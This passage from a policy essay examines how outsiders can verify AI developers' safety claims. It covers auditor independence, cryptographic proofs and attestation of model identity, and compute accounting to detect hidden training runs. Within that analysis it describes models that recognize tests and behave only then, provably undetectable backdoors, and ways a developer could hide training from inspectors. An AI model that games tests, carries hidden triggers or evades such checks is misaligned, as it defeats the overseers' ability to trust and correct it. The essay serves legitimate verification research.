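According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Brundage and colleagues judge that the California and New York laws cover information security fully but misuse and unintended behavior only in part. They also point out that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards. Companies generally must have a policy, but it may not have to be a good one, so an auditor could confirm that a company had fully followed its policy without learning whether the company was safe.

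The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside testing. It requires developers that sign it to get independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026. The developer chooses the evaluators, but their reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, which has legal power over the company.

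In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, citing CNN). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. If member companies paid a fixed fee and the body chose the testers, the arrangement would resemble the central fund in Gujarat. But the companies would share control of the fund, and all of them might prefer lenient tests. A foreign government would probably see the body as an American industry vouching for itself.

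Two weeks after those talks became public, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, which is also how Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms.

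The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with a government task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
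| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

All of these remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Oddly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before the deadline for writing its own standards, which the auditor would presumably apply.

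The arrangements differ in who controls the auditor and who learns the result:

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor sees | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The public, through the developer's own reports |
| EU code of practice | The developer | The model, with enough access to evaluate it | The AI Office |
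| Proposed industry body | Not settled | Advanced models before release | Not settled |
| White House accord | The developer | Not specified, beyond the controls | A committee of the developer's board |

Brundage and colleagues require that the money for an AAL-3 audit come from someone other than the audited company. Only the proposed industry body could meet this rule, and whether it did would depend on how it was funded. Brundage and colleagues had hoped to see progress on other ways of paying auditors by the same date that the accord sets as its deadline for hiring them.

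Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from a rule requiring them, but the objection is correct about the published terms.

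### Whom audits protect

Critics worry that audits will benefit companies more than the public. A developer with a favorable report can show it to customers, investors and judges. Brundage and colleagues see this as a benefit, since an audit could give a developer evidence in court that it took reasonable care. To someone harmed by a model, the same report may look like legal protection the company bought in advance. Some proposals would also limit a developer's legal liability in return for an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that granting broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

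Financial auditing is a discouraging precedent. Auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in fraud. The United States reformed its rules after Enron, but conflicts of interest persist, and the public still tends to think that an audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. An AI audit could create the same false confidence. People who read that a model "passed an independent audit" are unlikely to learn how limited the audit was, for example that it was done at level AAL-1 and took three weeks.

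Auditors who work inside a company may also grow too close to its staff. Chiodo told Krywko that these auditors get a badge and a desk and go for drinks on Friday nights, until "the staffers become almost your friends." Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Both also criticized Anthropic's right to redact what its evaluators publish. Dario Amodei had said the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable, but Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one." Gyges wrote that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

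Keeping auditors at a distance would not solve this. Chiodo himself says that auditors need access to people above all, because an auditor given a million documents can get no more done than one given none. Other professions usually let auditors in but limit their ties to the company. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, to wait before moving between auditing a company and working for it, and to disclose their financial relationships.

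Such rules are difficult to follow in a small field. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. In other professions, a firm that gets more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client raises doubts about its independence. A firm that audited only the six companies in the accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each. An accounting or security firm with thousands of other clients would stay below those thresholds, but it would probably know less about AI.

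Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect financial auditors. The AI version would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of firms that did them badly. They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members, which would make it easier for foreign skeptics to accept. Honest auditors would also need protection from lawsuits, because a small firm that could lose everything over one disputed finding might refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need examining. But if passing an audit also shielded developers from liability, victims might have nobody to sue.

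The Gujarat results are the best evidence against the critics, since better auditing there reduced pollution as well as improving the paperwork. They also support much of the criticism, because Gujarat's old system mainly protected polluters despite having certified auditors, yearly reports and legal backing. Current AI commitments share that system's most important flaw, which is that the company picks and pays the auditor. The White House accord is weaker in one respect, because its audit reports go to the company's own board rather than to a regulator, as they did in Gujarat.

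## Proving facts about a model without revealing it

Every auditor who sees a developer's secrets could leak them, and a rival government's auditors might intend to. Cryptographic methods can prove a fact about a secret without revealing it, and some now work on large language models. These methods suit the identity claim best because it has a yes-or-no answer.

### Secrets on both sides

A developer wants to keep its model's weights, its design and the details of its safeguards private. Evaluators want to keep their test questions private, because the developer could train its next model on them and because questions about hacking or biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants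 to keep private. They argue that current arrangements neglect the evaluator's need for privacy.

An evaluator who tests a commercial model normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers. For this reason, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, not the fully secret one. Some companies promise "zero data retention", but customers can't see whether the software retains their data. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several companies that run AI models, some involving requests marked for zero retention. Kang (2026) says in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such companies, then removed 125 of their endpoints from its zero-retention list.

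Each side also needs assurance that the other isn't cheating. A developer might worry that the evaluator will change the grading after seeing the answers. The evaluator has to worry that the developer will swap models, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an ID that reveals nothing about it. That would help with honest mistakes, but a dishonest developer could attach the same ID to a different model.

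### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment is an ID that the developer cannot move to another model. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. Suppose that in March a developer hashes the file of weights together with a long random number and publishes the resulting string. Without the random number, anyone who suspected that the model was a copy of a public one could hash the public one and compare. In June, an inspector who is given the file and the random number can hash them again and check that the result matches the published string.

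The skeptic still has to trust the hash function and know that the developer published the same string to everyone. A commitment alone also proves very little, because it fixes which file the developer is talking about, but the developer may be using a different file to serve customers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that the committed model gave a certain answer without letting anyone see the model. Such a proof has three properties. An honest developer can always produce one, a dishonest developer has almost no chance of producing a false one that passes, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. For a language model, it works roughly like this:

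1. The developer runs the committed model on the prompt and records every intermediate number.
2. It writes the run as equations that link each number to earlier ones.
3. It commits to the whole record, so that it can't adjust the numbers later.
4. The checker sends random challenges, each of which tests a vast number of equations at once.
5. The developer answers, after mixing in random numbers that keep the answers from revealing the weights.

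In practice, the developer generates the challenges by hashing its commitments, so it can make the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

A simpler problem shows how a checker can test so many equations at once. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications of individual numbers. The checker can instead pick a random column of 10,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes 300 million. If the arithmetic uses about two billion possible values, as in some recent systems, a wrong C has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. Real proof systems use more elaborate versions of this check and keep the tables hidden.

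The skeptic has to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proofs. Some systems, such as the one described in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), also need special starting parameters, and whoever generates them may know a secret that makes it possible to forge proofs. The parameters should therefore come from a ceremony that no single party controls. The paper's prototype generated its own, which is fine for measuring speed but would not satisfy anyone who distrusted the developer.

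A developer can prove a model's score without revealing the model to the evaluator, by proving that the model produced each answer and that the grading was correct. But the developer has to run the model on the questions, so it sees them. The evaluator can at least commit to the questions and the grading rule beforehand, so that neither side can change anything after the test, though the questions can't be reused once the developer has seen them.

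### Attestation

A secure chip can keep the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions secret from each other. It has a sealed area, often called an enclave, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer and the evaluator send their weights and questions to the enclave in encrypted form. The chip hashes the program and the weights, runs the test and releases only the result the parties agreed to share. It then signs a report of these steps with a key that the manufacturer controls. If both sides have read the program beforehand, they can check that its hash matches the one in the report.

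This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip just runs the model. However, the skeptic has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a Chinese ministry would have to trust chips from American companies. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to leaks through side channels, such as timing, among the things the skeptic has to trust. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's secure systems, in some cases including keys that sign attestations. Their equipment cost under $1,000, but they needed physical access to the machine. A developer has that access to every machine in its own data center, so a skeptic who suspects the developer should want the test to run somewhere else.

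### The model tested in March and the model in use in June

Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March, and in June the developer claims that customers are still getting the same one. The parties could check this claim as follows:

1. Before the March tests, the developer publishes a commitment to the weights and to everything else that affects the answers, such as hidden instructions and safety filters.
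2. The evaluator asks for proofs of a random selection of the March answers. Otherwise the developer could commit to one model and let the evaluator test another.
3. In June the evaluator collects replies through ordinary customer accounts, picks some at random, and asks the developer to prove that each came from the system committed to in March.

The evaluator chooses which replies to check only after the developer has sent them, so the developer can't use the March model just for the replies that will be checked. By the rule of three, if 1% of replies came from a different model, checking 300 at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

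This would be awkward for a product like Fable 5, which routes some topics to Claude Opus 4.8. Those replies would fail the check even though nobody had cheated, unless the commitment covered both models and the filter that chooses between them. Every update would also need a new commitment and, strictly speaking, new tests. The check covers only versions that ordinary accounts can reach, not custom or internal ones.

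With attestation, each machine that serves customers would sign a report of the weights it had loaded, and the evaluator would compare that report with the March commitment. This could cover every reply with little overhead, but it would only convince people who are willing to trust the chips.

### Early proofs and tests in secure hardware

The first proofs covered small networks. In 2021, zkCNN proved the output of an image classifier with 15 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) in about a minute and a half. By 2024, zkLLM could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. zkGPT later proved runs of GPT-2, a much smaller model, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large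 models.

Secure hardware looked more practical. In 2025, researchers at Cambridge built a prototype called Attestable Audits, which ran standard safety tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave and signed the results. OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology, ran a pilot with Anthropic and AISI in which an enclave held both a model and an evaluator's questions. The pilot used public stand-ins, with GPT-2 in place of Claude, so it tested the procedure but not whether Anthropic would put its best model into an enclave for a government, or whether the enclave would withstand a determined attack.

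Anthropic has its own reasons to want such hardware. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, describes how to keep data encrypted except inside servers that can be verified as trustworthy. One of the design's two purposes is to protect model weights from theft. A developer that built this for security would already have much of what it needed to prove identity to outsiders, so attestation would take it less extra work than the alternatives.

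### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that zero-knowledge proofs could now handle a model of nearly frontier size. Its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a free research prototype built with academic colleagues. A provider using FlashProve commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) adds that regulators could use them to make sure companies serve only approved models.

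The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion at a time. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main figures. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One Nvidia H100 chip can then prove about 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. The proof for a request of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can check it in 17 seconds. Proving uses about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load the team tested.

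Proving every reply this way would take a company too much computing time. But the June check needs only 300 proofs, which one chip could produce in about 47 minutes for a model like Maverick. Computing time is therefore no longer a good excuse for refusing spot checks, at least on short requests.

Accuracy is a more serious problem. Chips normally run models with rounded decimals, and the results can change slightly with the order of the additions. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that this version's first choice of next token differed from that of the standard 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Some of the difference probably comes from the compressed copy of the weights that the team used. If the differences were independent, fewer than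 1 in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would be identical, even at the lower rate. An honest developer that served the ordinary model could often fail to prove its own replies, and an inspector couldn't tell these failures from cheating.

FlashProve's proofs are also limited in what they cover. By default, each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Chatbots usually pick at random among several likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check that they did this properly. It also does not detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

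Solberg's own system, Sable, avoids the mismatch by having the company serve customers the whole-number version. On a model with 32 billion parameters, this version disagreed with the ordinary one at 13.7% of positions but scored only 1.4 percentage points lower on a broad knowledge test and 0.6 points lower on math problems, so customers might not notice the difference. A regulator should still insist on testing the whole-number version in March, because two versions with similar scores could respond differently to a rare dangerous request. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them could reveal the weights, so for now the system suits models whose weights are already public.

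Song, an independent researcher, takes the opposite approach and leaves the ordinary model unchanged. Each step of the computation has to be right only to within normal rounding error, and the proof covers a random sample of the steps. A provider that does half the work wrongly has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of passing 105 random checks. That many checks are needed because a cheating provider can retry in private until the checks happen to miss its errors. Even after 2⁶⁴ tries, its chance of success is about 1 in 2⁴¹. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take more than six times as many checks. So far, Song has made full proofs only for models much smaller than Maverick.

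| System | Largest model | Cost of proving | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per run | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 size | About 22 seconds per run | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use at a time | 72 to 94 times normal use | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times normal use | No |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | Reduced by proving only a sample of the layers | No |

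The last three systems date from the second half of 2026. Their overheads are not directly comparable, because each team used its own baseline for normal use.

Users of FlashProve must also trust its software. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol accepts only true statements. But Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean version and the code people run may not match exactly. The team did not formally check the program that makes the proofs. A separate program checks them, so a bug in the first program shouldn't let a false proof pass. But it could leak the weights, a risk Anthropic would have to take if it used FlashProve on Claude.

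### A correct computation can come from an unsafe model

If all of this worked perfectly, the skeptic would know that the March and June models were the same, but both could still be dangerous. A proof that a model refused 1,000 questions about weapons doesn't show that it would refuse the next one. The proof would also be valid if the model refused only because it recognized the test.

A proof can remove some of the ways to get an automatic pass. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 45% chance that the developer would fake the result or swap the model, and separately a 10% chance that an unsafe model would recognize the test and behave. The chance of an automatic pass, d, is then about 50%, and even a perfect result has a likelihood ratio of at most 2. A proof that ruled out faking and swapping would cut d to 10% and raise the limit to 10. The remaining 10% is the chance that the model recognizes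 the test, and reducing it requires better tests.

Better tests may not exist for one kind of fault, a deliberately hidden backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, considers backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can change the classifier's answer to almost any input by altering the input slightly. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient test can find it by querying the model. The tester can't find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. Passing such a test therefore has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, however many questions the tester asks.

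For some simple types of model, Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. They did not prove this for large language models. Their theorems show that a skilled and malicious trainer could plant a backdoor, not that ordinary models contain them. In later work, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to remove some backdoors without finding them first, though only for mathematically simple tasks.

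Hidden backdoors matter most to a foreign government that suspects the developer itself. The government could have flawless proof that it is using the model that was tested, and a year of clean test results, and someone else could still control that model with a secret key. Proofs about how the developer trained the model might help, since the government could then ask for a training process that leaves no opportunity to plant a backdoor.

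### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They asked the public to believe this while withholding almost all the evidence. They did not name the algorithms, and they are keeping their methods and the exact timeline of the discoveries secret. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They said the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the government wants everyone to adopt quickly.

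Official warnings three days earlier had caused confusion. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but that it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

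The best public evidence came from Britain. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the country's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. This should be strong evidence for critics who suspect the companies of advertising, because the agency sells no AI and would be embarrassed to be wrong. It should be less convincing in Beijing, since Britain is a close American ally and heard about the discovery from Washington. Both companies are also moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. Moving early is a burden, but they would have had to move eventually.

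For some weaknesses, the companies could have convinced doubters without a zero-knowledge proof. If they could break a widely used type of key, a skeptic could create a new public key and ask them for the matching private key. A correct answer would be nearly conclusive and would reveal nothing about the method. But the weaknesses may make attacks easier without making them practical. Bloomingbit (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

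A zero-knowledge proof could cover the harder case. The companies would write their result as a theorem, for instance that an attack can break a certain algorithm in fewer than a certain number of steps, and prove it in Lean. They would then prove that they have a valid Lean proof without showing it. In 2024, cryptographers at Stanford built a system for this called zkPi, but it could handle only a minority of the theorems in Lean's main mathematics library. A theorem that names the algorithm would also tell attackers where to look, so the companies could instead prove that at least one algorithm on a list of 20 has such a weakness.

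Researchers have used zero-knowledge proofs this way before. In 2023 a team built Cheesecloth, which can prove that a program has a security flaw without revealing how to exploit it. The team demonstrated it on flaws that were already public, including Heartbleed, a bug in software that protects web traffic. In March 2026 Google's quantum computing researchers used a zero-knowledge proof for a new and dangerous result, a design that would let a future quantum computer break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with much less hardware than earlier estimates required. They kept the design secret and published a proof that it was the stated size and gave correct answers on thousands of test inputs.

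The security company Trail of Bits then exploited bugs in the program that Google used to define what counted as a valid design. This let it produce a proof that it had an even better design, when it did not. Google fixed the bugs. Skeptics should therefore want time to attack the software behind a proof before they rely on the proof, particularly when the prover wrote the software.

The choice of proof system would have mattered too. The Rupture Brief notes that the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, which underlie Bitcoin's signatures. *Seal, Then Sample* relies on elliptic curves, and *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that depends on a related problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. If the new weaknesses affected these systems, someone who knew about them might be able to forge proofs. FlashProve instead relies on hash functions, which Anthropic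 expects to withstand quantum computers.

A zero-knowledge proof could probably have shown even a hostile government that the companies had found real weaknesses, but preparing one might have taken months, and the companies wanted to warn people quickly. It could not have supported their more reassuring claim that the weaknesses are no immediate threat. That claim depends on whether anyone else has found them, and the companies have no record of other people's discoveries on which to base a proof.

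## Showing that no training run is hidden

A cryptographic proof covers only a model that the developer has disclosed. Even strong evidence about disclosed models doesn't solve the completeness problem, because the company could also have a dangerous model that outsiders don't know about.

Inspectors can check for hidden training runs by tracking how a developer uses its chips, a method called compute accounting. A large training run needs thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and only a few companies can make them. Other inputs are harder to track, because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that they are easy to hide. Inspectors can start from a list of the developer's chips and ask what each one was doing. If declared work accounts for nearly all of the chip time, too little is left over for a large hidden run.

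### How much chip time a hidden run needs

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that speed (their utilization). Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

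A hidden training run of 10²⁵ operations would use about 3% of the developer's chip time, so the developer has to account for about 97% of that time to rule one out.

Inspectors don't have to examine every hour of every chip. Suppose that each check picks a random chip at a random moment and finds out which job it was running. If a hidden job takes up 3% of the chip time, a single check misses it 97% of the time. All of 100 checks miss it with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they catch it with a probability of about 95%. Smaller runs need many more checks:

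| Hidden run (operations) | Share of chip time | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32% | 8 |
| 10²⁵ | 3.2% | 92 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.32% | about 930 |
| 10²³ | 0.032% | about 9,300 |

These figures assume that the list of chips is complete, that the developer can't predict the checks or alter the records, and that inspectors always recognize a hidden job when they check it. If they recognize it only half the time, 100 checks have a 78% chance of catching it. If the developer can disguise the job every time, extra checks don't help. A skeptic who thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer can do this should give 100 clean checks a likelihood ratio of about 7, compared with 21 for someone who rules it out.

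The developer gains little by running the hidden job more slowly. Spread over a year, the job would use only 0.8% of the chip time, but inspectors working at the same rate would have made about 400 checks by then. Growth in the developer's fleet is a bigger problem for inspectors. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the developer's fleet grew at that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take up only 1% of the fleet's chip time after one year, and inspectors would need about 300 checks. After two years it would take up 0.3%, and they would need about 1,000.

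Inspectors who compare totals instead of checking individual chips need to know how efficiently the chips ran. Utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the engineers' skill. Suppose a developer reports its jobs truthfully but claims 40% utilization when the true figure was 45%. The declared work would then have taken only 89% of the chip time, and the other 11% would be enough for almost four hidden runs of 10²⁵ operations each.

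### Where a run could hide

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes three ways a developer could hide a forbidden training run. It could pass the run off as a permitted one, leave it out of the record of a known data center, or carry it out in a data center that inspectors don't know about. A developer that cheats will choose the method least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of hidden runs in known data centers but only 30% of those elsewhere, the system as a whole would catch such a developer only about 30% of the time.

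The paper describes six largely independent ways to check, which it calls layers:

| Layer | How it would work | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Partly available, but probably hackable |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, which inspectors compare with the declared work | Unsolved problems in the analysis |
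| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in private | Nearly ready, but of unclear reliability |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Nearly ready, but of unclear reliability |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other's projects | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible countermeasure for every tactic they identified for circumventing these layers, but they expect that the technical layers can still be circumvented until there is substantial further research.

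### Random snapshots and training records

An influential early design came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). It works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and records a hash of them.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
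3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. The developer has to produce a transcript that explains each hash, and inspectors test whether the transcript is genuine.

The countries that make the chips track who owns them, so that nobody can build up a secret stock. The design relies on the huge number of weights in a model, which would probably make it very hard to invent a false training history that leads to exactly the weights the chip recorded.

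Shavit calculated that inspectors would need to examine about 771 chips a year, out of 100,000, to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, they would need to examine about 24,300. Monitoring ten million faster chips worldwide for the larger run would take around 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

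The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the permitted size, because a snapshot from the first half could have come from a legal run. Shavit also conceded that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The same chips are also used for other work, such as climate modeling, so some would have to be exempt until inspectors could reliably distinguish that work from training.

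Researchers often call the testing of a transcript proof of learning, or proof of training data. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen segments of the training on the declared data and compare the results. If 5% of the segments are fake and repeating a fake segment always exposes it, 59 repeats have a 95% chance of finding one. But repeats of genuine segments can differ slightly because of rounding, as they do with FlashProve, so inspectors have to accept near matches, which makes forgery somewhat easier. A developer could also design its data or code to pass the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an open research problem.

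### Meters and network limits

Newer work tries to recognize training from outside the chip, so that inspectors don't have to trust the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing to a chip. A program learned what the current looked like during permitted work, here answering users' requests or sitting idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson used five strategies to disguise it. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, usually within seconds. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.6%.

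The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate well, but if 100,000 chips each produced alarms that often, inspectors would get about 270,000 a day. They would have to combine readings over longer periods or raise the threshold for an alarm. The program can also miss hidden training if the operator secretly trained a model while the program was learning what permitted work looks like.

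A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler. During training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of work together, so the building's power use has a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tracked that rhythm in simulated data and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. Only one of eight ways to hide a run worked, and even its strongest form failed at least 87% of the time over a full day. In small-scale training, it also required 93% to 267% more computing power to produce an equally good model. If large runs needed the same proportion of extra computing power, the 3% of chip time in the earlier example would become 6% to 12%, which random checks would catch more easily. The method still has to be shown to work in a real data center.

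In both experiments, training counts as forbidden and other uses as allowed, so the methods suit a pause on training better than a cap on it. If a developer openly trains models every day, the methods would constantly flag its declared runs. Inspectors would then have to tell hidden runs from declared ones, which is harder.

Another approach is to make a large run impossible on some of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (a 2025 survey) suggests dividing chips into small groups with slow connections between them. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates constantly, so slow connections would keep the groups from combining their work. The chips could still serve customers, because answering a request takes far less communication. Inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody had added faster cables.

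### Chips that record or limit their own use

A chip could keep a signed log of everything it ran, using the same kind of hardware that attestation uses. It could also be designed to slow down unless someone renews its license, so chips in a secret data center would soon become useless.

No outside sensor could match the detail of such a log, but the hardware isn't yet secure enough for an inspector who distrusts its owner to rely on. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in a chip after they have sold it, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

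Whoever issues the licenses could also shut down a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues mention two safeguards. Any shutdown could require approval from several parties, or the owner could issue its own licenses while inspectors watched, which would give the inspectors information but no veto.

### People who would know about a secret run

Large AI projects need many people, any of whom could report a hidden training run. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If 100 people knew about a hidden run and each had an independent 3% chance of reporting it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would. With only ten people, the chance falls to 26%. Employees' decisions aren't independent, because a company can choose loyal staff and watch them closely. A secret project will also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the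 research.

To make reporting easier, Baker and colleagues suggest that a company regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control, all for the same length of time, so that the company can't tell who talked. Each employee could privately compare the company's declarations with what they know from their own work. An engineer who hadn't known anything was wrong might notice that the declared training data is not what the team used. Construction workers, chip suppliers and accountants could expose a secret data center.

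Rewarding whistleblowers would help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded them about $600 million in 2023, under a program that pays 10% to 30% of the fines a tip helps bring in. To discourage false accusations, a similar program for AI could pay only for independently confirmed reports.

These programs need no new technology, so a developer could start one now. An offer to pay, say, $50 million for proof of an undisclosed run would cost an honest company almost nothing, but it could cost a company hiding a run the full reward. The offer would therefore be a costly signal, but only if employees believed the company would let them collect.

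### What outsiders can measure without permission

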